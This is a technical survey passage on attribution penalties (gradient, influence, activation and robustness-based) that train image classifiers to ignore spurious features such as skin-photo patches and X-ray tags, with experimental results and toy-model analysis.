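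### Adding up gradients along a path

A different remedy for flat regions is to measure the gradient at many points between the example and some reference input. Integrated gradients, an attribution method from 2017, does this along a straight line from a reference x′ to the example x:

IG_i(x, x′) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. For h, the line from s = −1 to s = +1 crosses the steep part, and the attribution is 2, equal to the change in output. But the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations per example, and the result depends on the reference. For example, with a black image as reference, black pixels always get zero attribution.

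Erion and colleagues proposed expected gradients, which averages over references drawn from the training data:

EG_i(x) = E[(x_i − x′_i) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i]

Here x′ is a random training example and α is a random number between 0 and 1. A program can estimate this average by sampling. Erion and colleagues found that one sample per example at each training step was enough, since the errors average out over many steps. With one sample, the penalty takes about as much computation as the ordinary gradient penalty.

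If half the training images have a patch, the expected gradient of h at s = +1 is 1. A single sample is zero 95% of the time and 20 otherwise, because only a tenth of each line from −1 to +1 lies on the steep part. Squaring each sample gives an average penalty of 20, whereas squaring the expected gradient gives 1, so the penalty on the attribution is inaccurate. This may be helpful, because the penalty vanishes only if the gradient is zero almost everywhere on the lines between training examples, which is a stronger requirement than a zero gradient at the examples themselves.

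Erion and colleagues were less interested in masks than in what they call attribution priors, which are penalties on any differentiable function of the attributions. In an image, they penalised differences between neighbouring pixels:

Σ_i,j |φ_i+1,j − φ_i,j| + |φ_i,j+1 − φ_i,j|

where φ_i,j is the attribution of the pixel in row i and column j. For gene data, they penalised differences in importance between genes that interact. For medical records, they rewarded attributions concentrated on a few measurements. None of these priors names a spurious feature. They suit a user who knows how importance should be distributed but not which inputs to rule out.

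The image prior made networks more robust to random noise, but accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 93% to 85%. When accuracy had to stay within one percentage point of the baseline, robustness improved only modestly. The gene prior gives better evidence that the choice of attribution matters. It improved predictions of how leukaemia patients' cells respond to drugs, whereas applying the same prior to plain gradients did not help significantly, and neither did a prior based on a random network of genes.

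A better attribution method does not always make a better penalty against a known spurious feature, though. On their harder version of Decoy MNIST, Heo and colleagues got 26.7% accuracy when they penalised integrated gradients and 72.5% when they penalised plain gradients.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, found a way to get integrated gradients from a single gradient calculation. They remove the bias terms from every layer of a ReLU network. Doubling the input then doubles the output, and more generally F(αx) = αF(x) for any α ≥ 0. The gradient is therefore the same all the way along the line from the zero input to x, and the integral reduces to

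IG_i(x, 0) = x_i · ∂F(x)/∂x_i

Removing the biases reportedly lowers accuracy surprisingly little. However, the reference must be the zero input, so if zero means black, a nearly black square like the one beside the digit 9 in Decoy MNIST gets little attribution even when the network relies on it.

A bias-free network can also evade the penalty in another way. Consider

F(c, s) = 10·max(s + 0.1c, 0) − 10·max(s − 0.1c, 0)

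At c = 1, the output is 2 with a patch (s = +1) and 0 without one (s = −1). Yet the gradient with respect to s is zero in both cases, so the whole output counts as the contribution of c. The attributions still satisfy completeness, but they compare each photograph with a blank image, whereas the user wants to know how adding or removing the patch would change the output. Expected gradients would detect the dependence here, because some of its references have the opposite value of s.

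### Influence on training

The methods so far treat the trained network as fixed and ask how its output depends on the input. Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, in *Right for Better Reasons* (2021), brought in influence functions, which estimate how a change to a training example would change the network's parameters. For a training example z with input x, the influence on the parameters is

H⁻¹ ∇_x ∇_θ L(z, θ)

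where L is the loss and H is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the parameters. Shao and colleagues mainly want to know which change to the example would alter the model most. The factor ∇_x ∇_θ L gives that direction, so they replace H⁻¹ with the identity matrix and add up what remains over the parameters. They multiply this by the input gradient, apply the mask and square the result. The penalty is therefore large at a marked pixel only if changing that pixel would alter both the prediction and the training update.

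Because the penalty is a product, it is zero wherever the input gradient is zero, so it again fails to penalise the function h. The method also still works value by value, and Shao and colleagues note that it cannot handle feedback such as "color is not relevant for this classification".

One test of the influence penalty used photographs of horses and dogs in which a source tag in the corner indicated the animal. With the tag area randomised, accuracy was 71% for the unpenalised network, 81% with the gradient penalty and 84% with the influence penalty. With everything except the tag area randomised, a network that ignores the tag should do badly. Accuracy was then 74% for the unpenalised network, 65% with the gradient penalty and 76% with the influence penalty. By this second measure, the gradient penalty reduced the network's ability to use the tag, but the influence penalty did not.

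The results were better on images of plant leaves, where the background was the spurious feature. Accuracy with only the background intact fell from 70% to 51%, about chance, and accuracy with the background randomised rose from 50% to 62%. The gradient penalty gave 54% on both tests.

### Penalising activations

Each hidden layer of a convolutional network keeps the rough layout of the image, so a user can shrink a mask to the layer's size and apply a penalty there.

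Grad-CAM, a popular way of drawing heatmaps, combines such activations with gradients. It takes the channels A_k of a late convolutional layer and computes

map = max(Σ_k a_k·A_k, 0)

where a_k is the derivative of the class score with respect to channel k, averaged over positions. A Grad-CAM penalty shrinks this map inside the mask. Training still has to differentiate the gradients a_k, but these go back only as far as the chosen layer. The map is coarse, so a patch at the edge of a lesion may share a cell with it. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, tried Grad-CAM in a penalty for image transformers. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that standard networks get wrong, accuracy was 25.9%, compared with 27.8% for an attribution designed for transformers. On artistic renditions of objects, the gap was wider, at 43.3% against 48.5%.

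The targeted activation penalty, or TAP, drops the gradients altogether. Zhang, Williams and Toni, in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals* (2024), add up the ReLU outputs over all channels at each position of layer l to get an activation map A^l. The penalty is

(1/L) Σ_l ‖D(M, l) ⊙ A^l‖₁

where D(M, l) is the mask M, slightly enlarged and then shrunk to fit layer l, ⊙ means multiplication position by position, and L is the number of layers. In deep networks they apply it to only a few layers, spread across the depth.

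TAP is related to gradient penalties because a ReLU unit that outputs zero for a negative input also has a zero gradient. Zhang and colleagues prove that optimising the activations whose field of view includes a given pixel is enough to bring the gradient of a layer's output at that pixel to zero, because this pushes the units into their inactive state. The converse does not hold, since a unit can be highly active and have no effect on the diagnosis, and TAP would still penalise it. The result also applies only to fully optimised activations, whereas in practice the prediction loss opposes the penalty.

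Training is much faster with TAP than with the other two penalties. On VGG-16, it ran at 11.8 steps per second with TAP, 2.6 with the gradient penalty and 1.7 with the influence penalty, compared with 12.1 without any penalty. TAP needed no extra memory, while the gradient penalty more than doubled memory use.

Zhang and colleagues compared TAP with the gradient penalty and the influence penalty because both had done well in a 2023 comparison by Friedrich and colleagues. They added text tags to chest X-rays, "ABC" for healthy lungs and "XYZ" for pneumonia, and swapped the tags at test time. For all three architectures, networks trained with TAP performed about as well as networks trained on clean images. DenseNet-121 still depended on the tags when trained with the gradient penalty, as did VGG-16 with the influence penalty. On knee X-rays with five different tags, networks trained with TAP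 were much less sensitive to the tags than those trained with either of the other penalties. However, Zhang and colleagues chose λ using validation images with altered tags.

In these experiments every image carried a tag, so suppressing the network's response to the tag area removed the differences between images there. In the skin photographs, however, only benign images have patches. A network could learn to suppress its response to a patch but still respond to bare skin in the same place, and the lack of response would then indicate a patch. TAP might therefore work less well on the skin photographs.

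### Penalising a whole range of changes

Heo and colleagues argue that changing the attribution does not solve the underlying problem, which is that a gradient describes the network only infinitesimally close to each training example. Besides ReLU networks, they analysed a Gaussian process, which is a regression model that assumes some degree of smoothness. When they forced its gradient with respect to an irrelevant input to be zero at every training point, the output could still vary with that input, and the variation was small only if the model assumed very smooth functions.

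Their alternative is to change the marked inputs during training and require the prediction to stay correct:

ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max ℓ(f(x + ε ⊙ m), y)

Here ℓ is the prediction loss, m is the mask and α is the penalty weight. The maximum is over all changes ε in which no value exceeds κ in magnitude. The effect of the extra term depends on κ. For the function h at s = +1, a κ of 0.5 covers only values of s between 0.5 and 1.5, where h is flat, so the extra term has no effect on the use of the patch. With κ above 1.1, the range includes values at which h has switched to −1.

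Finding the worst change exactly is impractical, so they tried three approximations. The first averages the loss over random noise. The second searches for a bad change by taking seven gradient steps to increase the loss. The third, interval bound propagation, passes a lower and an upper limit for each input value through the network, which gives a guaranteed bound on the output. This method is fast but works well only for small networks.

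Random noise fails when many marked inputs carry the same information. Suppose D irrelevant inputs all equal the label, and one relevant input equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. After training with random noise on the irrelevant inputs, a linear model gives the relevant one a weight of K/(D + K). With K = 10, that weight is 0.5 for 10 irrelevant inputs but only 0.025 for 390. The noise averages out across pixels, so the model can still use the patch. The other approximations can also work poorly with large masks, so Heo and colleagues combined them with the gradient penalty.

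| Method | Harder Decoy MNIST, average accuracy | Plant leaves, worst class | Skin lesions, worst group | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 15.1% | 54.8% | 55.9% | 1× |
| Input gradient | 72.5% | 68.2% | 60.2% | 2.3× |
| Search for worst change | 67.6% | 78.5% | 64.4% | 4.9× |
| Interval bounds | 68.1% | 73.8% | 64.2% | 2.2× |
| Search + input gradient | 96.9% | 76.7% | 67.5% | 7.0× |
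| Bounds + input gradient | 96.9% | 80.1% | 65.2% | 3.5× |

The running times are for the skin photographs. The combination is very effective on the digits, where a network trained with either penalty alone misclassifies more than a quarter of the images. The improvement on skin lesions is much smaller. With search plus gradients, accuracy was about 70% on both malignant lesions and benign lesions without patches, compared with an average of about 68% for the unpenalised network.

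Heo and colleagues also covered the patches in benign photographs with the average colour of the patch area. Accuracy on these images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the network trained with the search, and from 98.5% to 81.6% for the one trained with interval bounds. Both figures varied by about 17 points between training runs. The networks still relied considerably on the patches.

Ghitu and colleagues put the two ideas into one term. They penalise the largest masked gradient found anywhere within a range of changes to the marked inputs:

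λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇_x f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, over all ξ with ‖ξ‖ < ε

If this gradient never exceeds δ within the range, moving the marked inputs a distance r changes the output by at most δr. This bound holds for finite changes and does not require smoothing the whole network. As with κ, the range must be large enough to cover the change the user is worried about.

The exact maximum is again infeasible to compute, so Ghitu and colleagues sample random points, search by gradient steps, or compute a guaranteed bound. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) had already used interval bounds on input gradients during training, to stop small changes to an image from altering its explanation. Ghitu and colleagues applied their versions to networks as large as ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, and BERT, a language model. Accuracy was about 6 points higher on average than with earlier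 methods, and masks for 20% of the training examples were enough.

### Transformers

Transformers use attention, in which each part of the input draws on other parts with varying weight. These weights seem to provide an attribution without further computation, and some methods penalise them directly. *GridVQA-X* (2026), for example, uses a loss on attention to help produce two vision-language models, one that uses the true spatial relations in an image and one that exploits planted shortcuts.

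Attention weights show where information comes from but not what the network does with it. Heo and colleagues penalised them in a small image transformer on the harder version of Decoy MNIST. The penalty raised accuracy only from 10% to 19%, while training on perturbed decoys gave an accuracy of 65%.

Elisha and colleagues instead use AttnLRP, which starts from the class score and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, until each image patch has a relevance Φ between 0 and 1. A language model lists visible parts of each class, such as a bird's beak and wings, and a segmentation model finds them in the images. The loss then has a term for each region:

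- inside the marked parts, the average of −log Φ, which is small when relevance is high
- outside them, the average of −log(1 − Φ), which is small when relevance is low

Another term keeps the network's predictions close to its original ones. Here the user specifies what is relevant, and everything else counts as irrelevant. This suits cases where the background is misleading, but it would wrongly penalise useful context that the language model failed to list.

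They fine-tuned existing networks on only 1,500 images. This raised a standard image transformer's accuracy on objects at unusual angles from 40.3% to 52.2%, compared with 44.8% for the input-gradient penalty under the same procedure. They also tested the loss with one term removed at a time. On ImageNet-A, fine-tuning with the full loss raised accuracy from 16.1% to 24.1%. Accuracy was still 24.1% without the term that rewards relevance inside the marked parts, but only 19.1% without the term that penalises relevance in the background. On artistic renditions, removing the reward lowered accuracy more than removing the penalty.

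Fine-tuning without such a penalty may leave a shortcut in place. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found a single attention head that focused on corner text instead of the lungs in 62% of 200 chest X-rays from COVID-19 patients. Painting over the text increased the head's attention to the lungs by half. After ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network, the head still favoured the text in 98.4% of the affected images.

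## Where the knowledge of irrelevant inputs comes from, and what happens when it is wrong

All of these penalties require someone to specify which inputs should not matter. People can do this in several ways, which differ greatly in how much work they take and how precise they are. If the specification is wrong, the network can perform worse than it would have with ordinary training.

### Masks, rules, word lists and boxes

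The most precise way to specify irrelevant inputs is with a separate mask for each example, such as an outline of the patch in each skin photograph. If the spurious feature is always in the same place, one fixed region is enough for the whole dataset. For text, the user can supply a list of words, such as "he" and "she", and a program can find every occurrence with almost no extra work.

A programmed rule can also mark the irrelevant regions, so that people don't have to draw them. Rieger and colleagues divided each photograph into regions of similar colour and marked as patches those whose average colour was far from a typical Caucasian skin tone. This works because a patch usually forms its own region, but on darker skin the rule might mark healthy skin as a patch. The penalised network gave less importance to patches whose colour was far from that skin tone than to patches closer to it.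 Rieger and colleagues suggest that the network can identify the former more easily. The rule may also have missed some skin-coloured patches, which would then have escaped the penalty.

Drawing masks by hand is slow. Cheng, Parkhi and Kirillov (2021) report in *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* that outlining one object in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, takes an average of 79.2 seconds. Drawing a bounding box takes 7 seconds, and judging whether a given point lies on the object takes 0.9 seconds. At these rates, outlining one patch in each of the 8,973 benign ISIC images that contain patches would take about 197 hours, and drawing boxes would take about 17 hours. Anyone can outline a patch, but outlining the diagnostic part of a lesion may require a dermatologist.

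Even expensive outlines are inexact. Cheng and colleagues' annotators agreed with the COCO masks on only 90% of points. Most disagreements were near an object's edge or where the COCO outline was imprecise. Boxes can be worse, and *What's the Point* (2015) cites an average error rate of 25% for drawing them.

### Guidance from a few boxes

A box around an object also contains some background. If a loss rewards attribution everywhere inside the box, it encourages the network to use that background. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, avoid this with a loss that depends only on the share of attribution inside the box:

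loss = prediction error − λ · (Σ_d M_d·A⁺_d) / (Σ_d A⁺_d)

Here M_d is 1 for pixels inside the box and 0 outside, and A⁺_d is the attribution of pixel d, with negative values set to zero. This "energy loss" lets the network concentrate on any part of the box. They compared it with an L1 loss, which minimises the difference between the attribution map and the box and so pushes the network to use the whole box evenly.

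On PASCAL VOC, a photograph dataset with 20 object classes, using boxes for 25 training images (1%) raised the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 percentage points. The F1 score fell by 0.3 points. Boxes for 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes for all of them. Enlarging the boxes by up to 50% made almost no difference with the energy loss, but made the results with the L1 loss markedly worse.

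These figures measure where the attribution falls, which may not be what the network relies on. A more direct test used Waterbirds-100, in which every training image shows a landbird on land or a waterbird on water. With boxes for 1% of the images, the energy loss raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 43.4% to 56.1%, and the L1 loss raised it to 51.1%. The gain is clear, but 56.1% is not much better than guessing between two classes.

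Rao and colleagues also reversed the task, training the network to classify the background and treating everything inside the box as irrelevant. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 56.6% to 62.8%.

### Correcting a model's explanations

Users may not know what to mark until they have seen what the model relies on. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed a procedure in which the user corrects the model's explanations as training proceeds:

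1. Train a model on the labelled examples.
2. Choose an informative example from a pool of unlabelled ones.
3. Compute the model's prediction and an attribution for it.
4. Show both to the user. If the prediction is wrong, the user gives the correct label. If the prediction is right but the attribution highlights something irrelevant, the user marks the irrelevant parts.
5. Add the example and any corrections to the training data, retrain, and return to step 2. Stop when the model is good enough or the budget runs out.

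The method turns each correction into counterexamples, which are copies of the example with the same label but a different value for the marked part. The new value can be random or taken from another example of the same class. This works for any kind of model, including those without gradients.

In the toy model, adding one copy of every example with a randomly drawn s reduces the weight on s from 0.67 to 0.22. Taking s from another example of the same class instead leaves the weight unchanged, because the new value predicts the label just as well as the old one.

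Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, added a way to turn the corrections into masks for a gradient penalty. They compared this penalty with counterexamples on pictures of clothing with a grey square in one corner, using simulated corrections that were always right. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one counterexample per image, and 85% with either three counterexamples per image or the gradient penalty.

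They then applied the penalty to the real problem of detecting a fungal disease in sugar beet. The data were 2,410 images of leaf discs on agar, a nutrient jelly, taken with a camera that records many wavelengths. An unpenalised network reached 99% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class), which seemed suspiciously high for a difficult task. Grad-CAM heatmaps showed that it identified diseased samples largely from the agar, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar under diseased leaves did reflect light differently.

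A plant physiologist judged that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction, so the team marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant and retrained the model. The heatmaps then highlighted the leaf, often the disease spots, and accuracy fell to 95%. The team had no test images without the agar signal, so they replaced the background with an average colour. Retraining raised accuracy on these images from 81% to 87% when the average came from the background, and from 50% to 82% when it came from whole images.

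On ordinary colour images, Schramowski and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.1 to 1,000, but the penalty never made the network ignore the background completely. The study is also a limited test of the interactive procedure, because the expert made one general judgement instead of correcting images one at a time. The researchers say the number of corrections needed in practice is still an open question.

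Asking experts for wrong reasons can help even when they don't know the right ones. Nobody could say what a valid explanation should look like for a leaf in the early stages of the disease, but the physiologist could still rule out the agar as a valid reason.

### Masks made by other models

Segmentation models, which outline objects automatically, have made masks much less work to produce. *CounterFactual Retrieval for Evidence-Aware Individual Animal Identification* (2026) used one called SAM 3 to help produce masks for about half a million annotations in 34 animal datasets, which would have taken about 11,000 hours to draw by hand at the COCO rate. It checked the quality against 400 hand-drawn masks.

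A segmentation model's masks don't show which objects matter for the task. In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained networks to match their Grad-CAM maps to masks from the original SAM. They write that this improved performance, but on one benchmark they report lower accuracy with the masks than without them on all four photo collections, including a drop from 80.3% to 77.7% on one collection. Some of the masks were fragmented, nearly empty or on the wrong part of the image.

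Hong and colleagues instead train a second network to produce the masks. It learns to select a region that lets the classifier predict the correct label, while the rest of the image does not. Its masks gave higher accuracy than SAM's on all four collections. When trained on one collection and tested on another, the classifier was more accurate than an ordinary network in 8 of 12 cases. However, this approach cannot recognise a spurious feature. If a patch predicts the label, training rewards the second network for including the patch in the "relevant" region.

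Someone still has to supply knowledge about the task, and a vision-language model can turn a short description into masks. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, ask an expert to describe each class in words. Their program then:

1. selects the training images on which the classifier is most confident, since shortcuts tend to be easy to learn
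2. groups the pixels with high attribution into clusters
3. asks GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, whether each cluster is relevant to the class
4. marks the irrelevant clusters and fine-tunes the classifier with the 2017 gradient penalty.

The test used knee X-rays, with hospital tags on 50% of the images of healthy knees and 2.5% of the images of arthritic ones. Only 256 images needed masks. The first step helped find tagged images, since 56% of the images it selected contained a tag, compared with 25% of images chosen at random.

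| Model that judged the clusters | Flagged clusters that contained part of a tag | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |

Better judgements seem to produce better classifiers, although the difference between the last two gains is small compared with the variation between training runs (6 and 9 points). When Koebler and colleagues used SAM to divide the images instead of clustering the attributions, GPT-4o's judgements were just as accurate but the gain was only 11 points. SAM often put the tag and part of the knee in the same segment, so marking the tag also marked core evidence.

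### Random errors and masks over core evidence

The toy model shows how much the type of error matters. Suppose the user marks the style feature s in a fraction q_s of the examples and the core feature c in a fraction q_c. The penalty is then λ(q_s·w_s² + q_c·w_c²), and the equations for the weights become

(2 + λq_c)·w_c + w_s = 1

w_c + (1.25 + λq_s)·w_s = 1

The table gives the solutions for λ = 10.

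| What the user marks | w_c | w_s | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with s reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.167 | 0.667 | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| s in every example | 0.477 | 0.047 | 86.4% | 81.6% |
| s in 90%, c in 10% | 0.311 | 0.067 | 88.7% | 78.2% |
| s in 50%, c in 50% | 0.123 | 0.140 | 96.9% | 45.1% |
| c in every example | 0.018 | 0.786 | 97.9% | 2.5% |

Random errors in a tenth of the marks do little harm, because the correct marks outweigh them. Even marking by coin toss is better than no penalty when s is reversed, because it has the same effect as weight decay, which spreads the weight more evenly between the two inputs.

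Consistently marking c instead of s is much worse. As λ grows, w_c goes to zero and w_s to 4/5, so the model comes to use s alone. Its accuracy is then 97.7% in training but 2.3% with s reversed, where the unpenalised model gets 9.0%. A user who checked accuracy on ordinary validation data would prefer the wrong mask to the right one, because the right one lowers accuracy more on that data.

Real errors are often closer to the consistent kind. *Contrastive Mask Fidelity* (2026) audited 10,731 image-class pairs from ten collections of aerial and satellite images and found systematic mask errors that depended on the class. A programmed rule can make the same mistake in every similar image, and collecting more masks the same way will not average it out.

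### A spurious feature that nobody listed

A perfect mask for one spurious feature does not stop the model from using others. Suppose the toy model has a second style feature t, with the same noise as s but independent of it. If the user penalises s strongly enough to remove it, the model is left with c and t, which is the original problem with t in place of s. Accuracy with t reversed is again only 9.0%. The same thing happened in practice with the skin-lesion networks, which used rulers with or without a penalty on patches.

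Marking everything outside the core region as irrelevant, as with the leaf discs, includes background features that nobody listed. This requires the user to know where all the core evidence is. Users can instead look for unlisted features in the model's explanations, as in Teso and Kersting's procedure, but this works only if they can notice the features there.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether post hoc explanations can reveal a spurious feature that the user doesn't already know about. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in images of one class. To confirm that a network relied on the planted signal, they added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more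 than 85% of these predictions switched to the signal's class, they counted the network as spurious. In normal networks, fewer than 10% switched for every signal.

They then scored the visual similarity between attribution maps, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and above 0.75 is high. When a spurious network received an image with a tag, its maps usually highlighted the tag. On the hand X-rays, input-gradient maps scored 0.65 for similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag.

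The maps of normal networks also highlighted the tag. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal networks were slightly closer to the ideal map (similarity 0.76) than those of spurious networks (0.71). A user who saw a highlighted tag could therefore penalise a feature that the network was not using. For the blurred background, none of the attribution methods worked reliably, even when the user knew what to look for.

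A user who has only images without the spurious signal can detect a network's reliance on it from attribution maps only if those maps look unusual. On hand X-rays, the gradient maps of spurious and normal networks did differ, with a similarity of just 0.37. But someone inspecting a single network has no normal network to compare it with, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the problem.

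They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier. They told only some participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings for the spurious classifier, which should be low.

| Explanation shown | Not told about signals | Told about signals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
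| Attribution maps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more cautious, but only those who had both a warning and concept scores clearly rejected the classifier. Concept scores measure how much the output depends on a property that someone has already named, so they are better for testing a suspected signal than for finding an unknown one.

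Automated searches do not rely on a person to spot spurious features. *RaVL* (2024), for example, clusters image regions, ranks the clusters to find spurious ones, and fine-tunes a vision-language model with a loss that takes those regions into account. This method can find a tag, but a blur across the whole background may not form a distinct region.

### Spurious evidence inside the object

Sometimes the spurious and core features occupy the same pixels. In the coloured digits, for example, no region mask can separate colour from shape. The leaf discs may have a less obvious version of this problem. After the researchers sprayed the diseased plants with spores, those plants spent two days in plastic bags at 100% humidity, while the control plants were untreated. If the humidity changed the leaves, the change would be inside the leaf region, so the penalty would not discourage the network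 from using it. Neither the heatmaps nor the tests with replaced backgrounds would reveal this.

A mask cannot represent a spurious feature such as overall brightness. Raising the brightness adds the same small amount to every pixel, so the output f changes at a rate equal to the sum of all the pixel gradients, Σ_d ∂f/∂x_d. The network can ignore brightness as long as this sum is zero. It can still respond to shape, because positive gradients at some pixels can cancel negative ones at others. A mask over the whole object pushes every gradient in it towards zero, which also suppresses the response to shape. To penalise only the sum, the user has to specify how the image changes when the spurious feature changes.

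## Tests of whether attribution penalties work for the stated reason

Attribution penalties rest on two claims, that the penalty moves a network's attribution away from the spurious input and that this shift is why the network does better when the spurious feature changes. Accuracy alone cannot confirm the second claim, because a penalty might raise accuracy in some other way. Several groups have therefore measured both attribution and generalisation, and found that the two often do not improve together.

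### Measuring the two parts

An *overlap* score compares an attribution map with a mask of the relevant region. If the mask M has n pixels, let A be the n pixels with the highest attribution. The overlap is the number of pixels in both A and M divided by the number in either. Since A and M are the same size, an overlap of 0.40 means that about 57% of the pixels in A are also in M, and 0.10 means about 18%. A random map scores about m/(2 − m) when the mask covers a share m of the image, so overlaps are comparable only between maps scored against the same masks.

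The *wrong-region share* instead uses a mask of the spurious region. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) set negative attributions to zero, rescale the map from 0 to 1, and highlight every pixel above a threshold, such as the average attribution over the test set. The score is the share of the spurious region that is highlighted. They caution that a low score does not show that the network uses the right evidence.

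The usual test of generalisation reverses the correlation between the spurious feature and the label in the test data. A network that still relies on the spurious feature then ranks sick patients below healthy ones, so its AUC falls below 0.5, the score for random guessing.

### Better generalisation without better attribution

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues expected attribution and generalisation to improve together. They trained an 18-layer image network with the 2017 gradient penalty and with four other methods that use the same masks.

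The first of these, GradMask, penalises

λ · ‖(1 − M) ⊙ ∂|ŷ₀ − ŷ₁|/∂x‖₂

where ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the scores of the two classes before the softmax, and M is 1 inside the relevant region and 0 outside. The 2017 penalty vanishes when the network gives both classes equal probability. GradMask has no such gap, because it differentiates the difference between the scores directly.

The second is activation matching, which they call ActDiff. It penalises

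λ · ‖o(x) − o(x̃)‖₂

where o is the output of a late layer before its activation function, and x̃ is a copy of the image with the pixels outside the mask shuffled at random. The shuffle is different every time the network sees the image. This loss contains no attribution at all, so it has more in common with style-invariance penalties, although the user still has to supply a mask. The third method pursues the same goal with a second network that tries to tell from the hidden layer whether the image was shuffled, while the first network learns to prevent this. The fourth, masked training, has no penalty and simply trains on the shuffled images.

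The first experiment used 500 synthetic images, and the network had to tell whether each contained one cross or two. A small box sat in the bottom left corner when there was one cross and in the bottom right when there were two. In the test images these positions were swapped. The unpenalised network relied on the box and had an AUC of 0. Masked training and activation matching solved the task. The two gradient penalties stopped the network from relying on the box, but training was unstable and never reached the best scores. Across all the runs, higher overlap went with higher AUC, as the theory predicts. Masked training was an exception, because its networks generalised well even though their maps still highlighted the box.

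The real data were two sets of chest X-rays. In the first set, the task was to detect an enlarged heart, and the images came from two hospital sources. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one source and 90% of the healthy patients from the other, and the test set reversed this. Attributions for networks trained on such data often give importance to the shoulder, so the mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image. In the second set, the task was to detect pneumonia, and the spurious feature was whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. The masks were boxes that radiologists had drawn around the signs of pneumonia. The table gives averages over ten runs, with overlap measured by input gradients.

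| Method | Hospital data, AUC | Hospital data, overlap | View data, AUC | View data, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2017 gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Activation matching | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Second network | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

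When hospital and disease were uncorrelated, the unpenalised network had an AUC of 0.93. GradMask and activation matching therefore recovered only a small part of the AUC lost to the correlation, although they substantially improved input-gradient overlap. Masked training recovered the most AUC without improving the overlap. Without the correlation, GradMask also raised the overlap from 0.48 to 0.55, but the AUC rose only from 0.93 to 0.94.

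The view data distinguish the two claims more clearly. Activation matching raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, but overlap fell slightly under input gradients and the study's two other attribution methods. GradMask had the best overlap but raised the AUC only to 0.49, which is no better than guessing. That increase shows that its networks stopped following the view, but not that they learned to recognise pneumonia.

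Some of these scores are weak evidence about the penalties. The search chose the smallest λ allowed, 0.0001, for the 2017 penalty on both X-ray datasets, so the penalty may have been almost inactive. Its poor score on the hospital data could easily come from the learning rate, which was about a twelfth of the unpenalised network's. When Viviano and colleagues widened the search for activation matching on the view data, it chose a λ of about 10⁻¹², and the AUC was 0.71. A term with that weight seems unlikely to have much effect, but they suspect that small masks make the penalty unusually powerful. The learning rate could also explain the score. It was about 600 times lower than the unpenalised network's, although the search for the unpenalised network had covered equally low rates.

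The searches also relied on validation images in which the correlation was already reversed. A further test used validation images with the same correlation as the training images and fixed λ at 1. On the view data, no penalty beat the unpenalised network, which had an AUC of 0.37. On the hospital data, GradMask still raised the AUC from 0.64 to 0.74, and masked training raised it to 0.78.

Viviano and colleagues studied small samples with large shifts in a medical setting, so they do not conclude that attribution and generalisation are unrelated everywhere. They add that methods that control attribution without masks might show a stronger link. But they doubt that attribution maps can be used to diagnose overfitting.

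### Better attribution without better accuracy

Friedrich and colleagues compared six methods. Four were penalties described earlier, which apply to input gradients, Grad-CAM maps, influence functions and contextual decomposition (CDEP). The fifth was Teso and Kersting's counterexamples, and the sixth was HINT, which rewards attribution on the relevant region instead of penalising it elsewhere.

On Decoy MNIST, all six methods raised accuracy from 79% to at least 96%. On clothing images with the same grey squares, three methods came close to or matched the 89.1% that a network reaches when the images have no squares, two recovered part of the lost accuracy, and HINT recovered none. On the skin photographs, none of the six improved accuracy.

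| Method | Clothing, accuracy | Skin, accuracy | Skin, wrong-region share by gradient | By Grad-CAM | By LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 88.4% | 33.2% | 35.2% | 63.6% |
| Input gradient | 89.4% | 88.1% | 16.6% | 27.4% | 58.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 78.6% | 88.4% | 11.9% | 0.9% | 34.7% |
| Influence | 87.6% | 80.3% | 17.2% | 28.5% | 58.0% |
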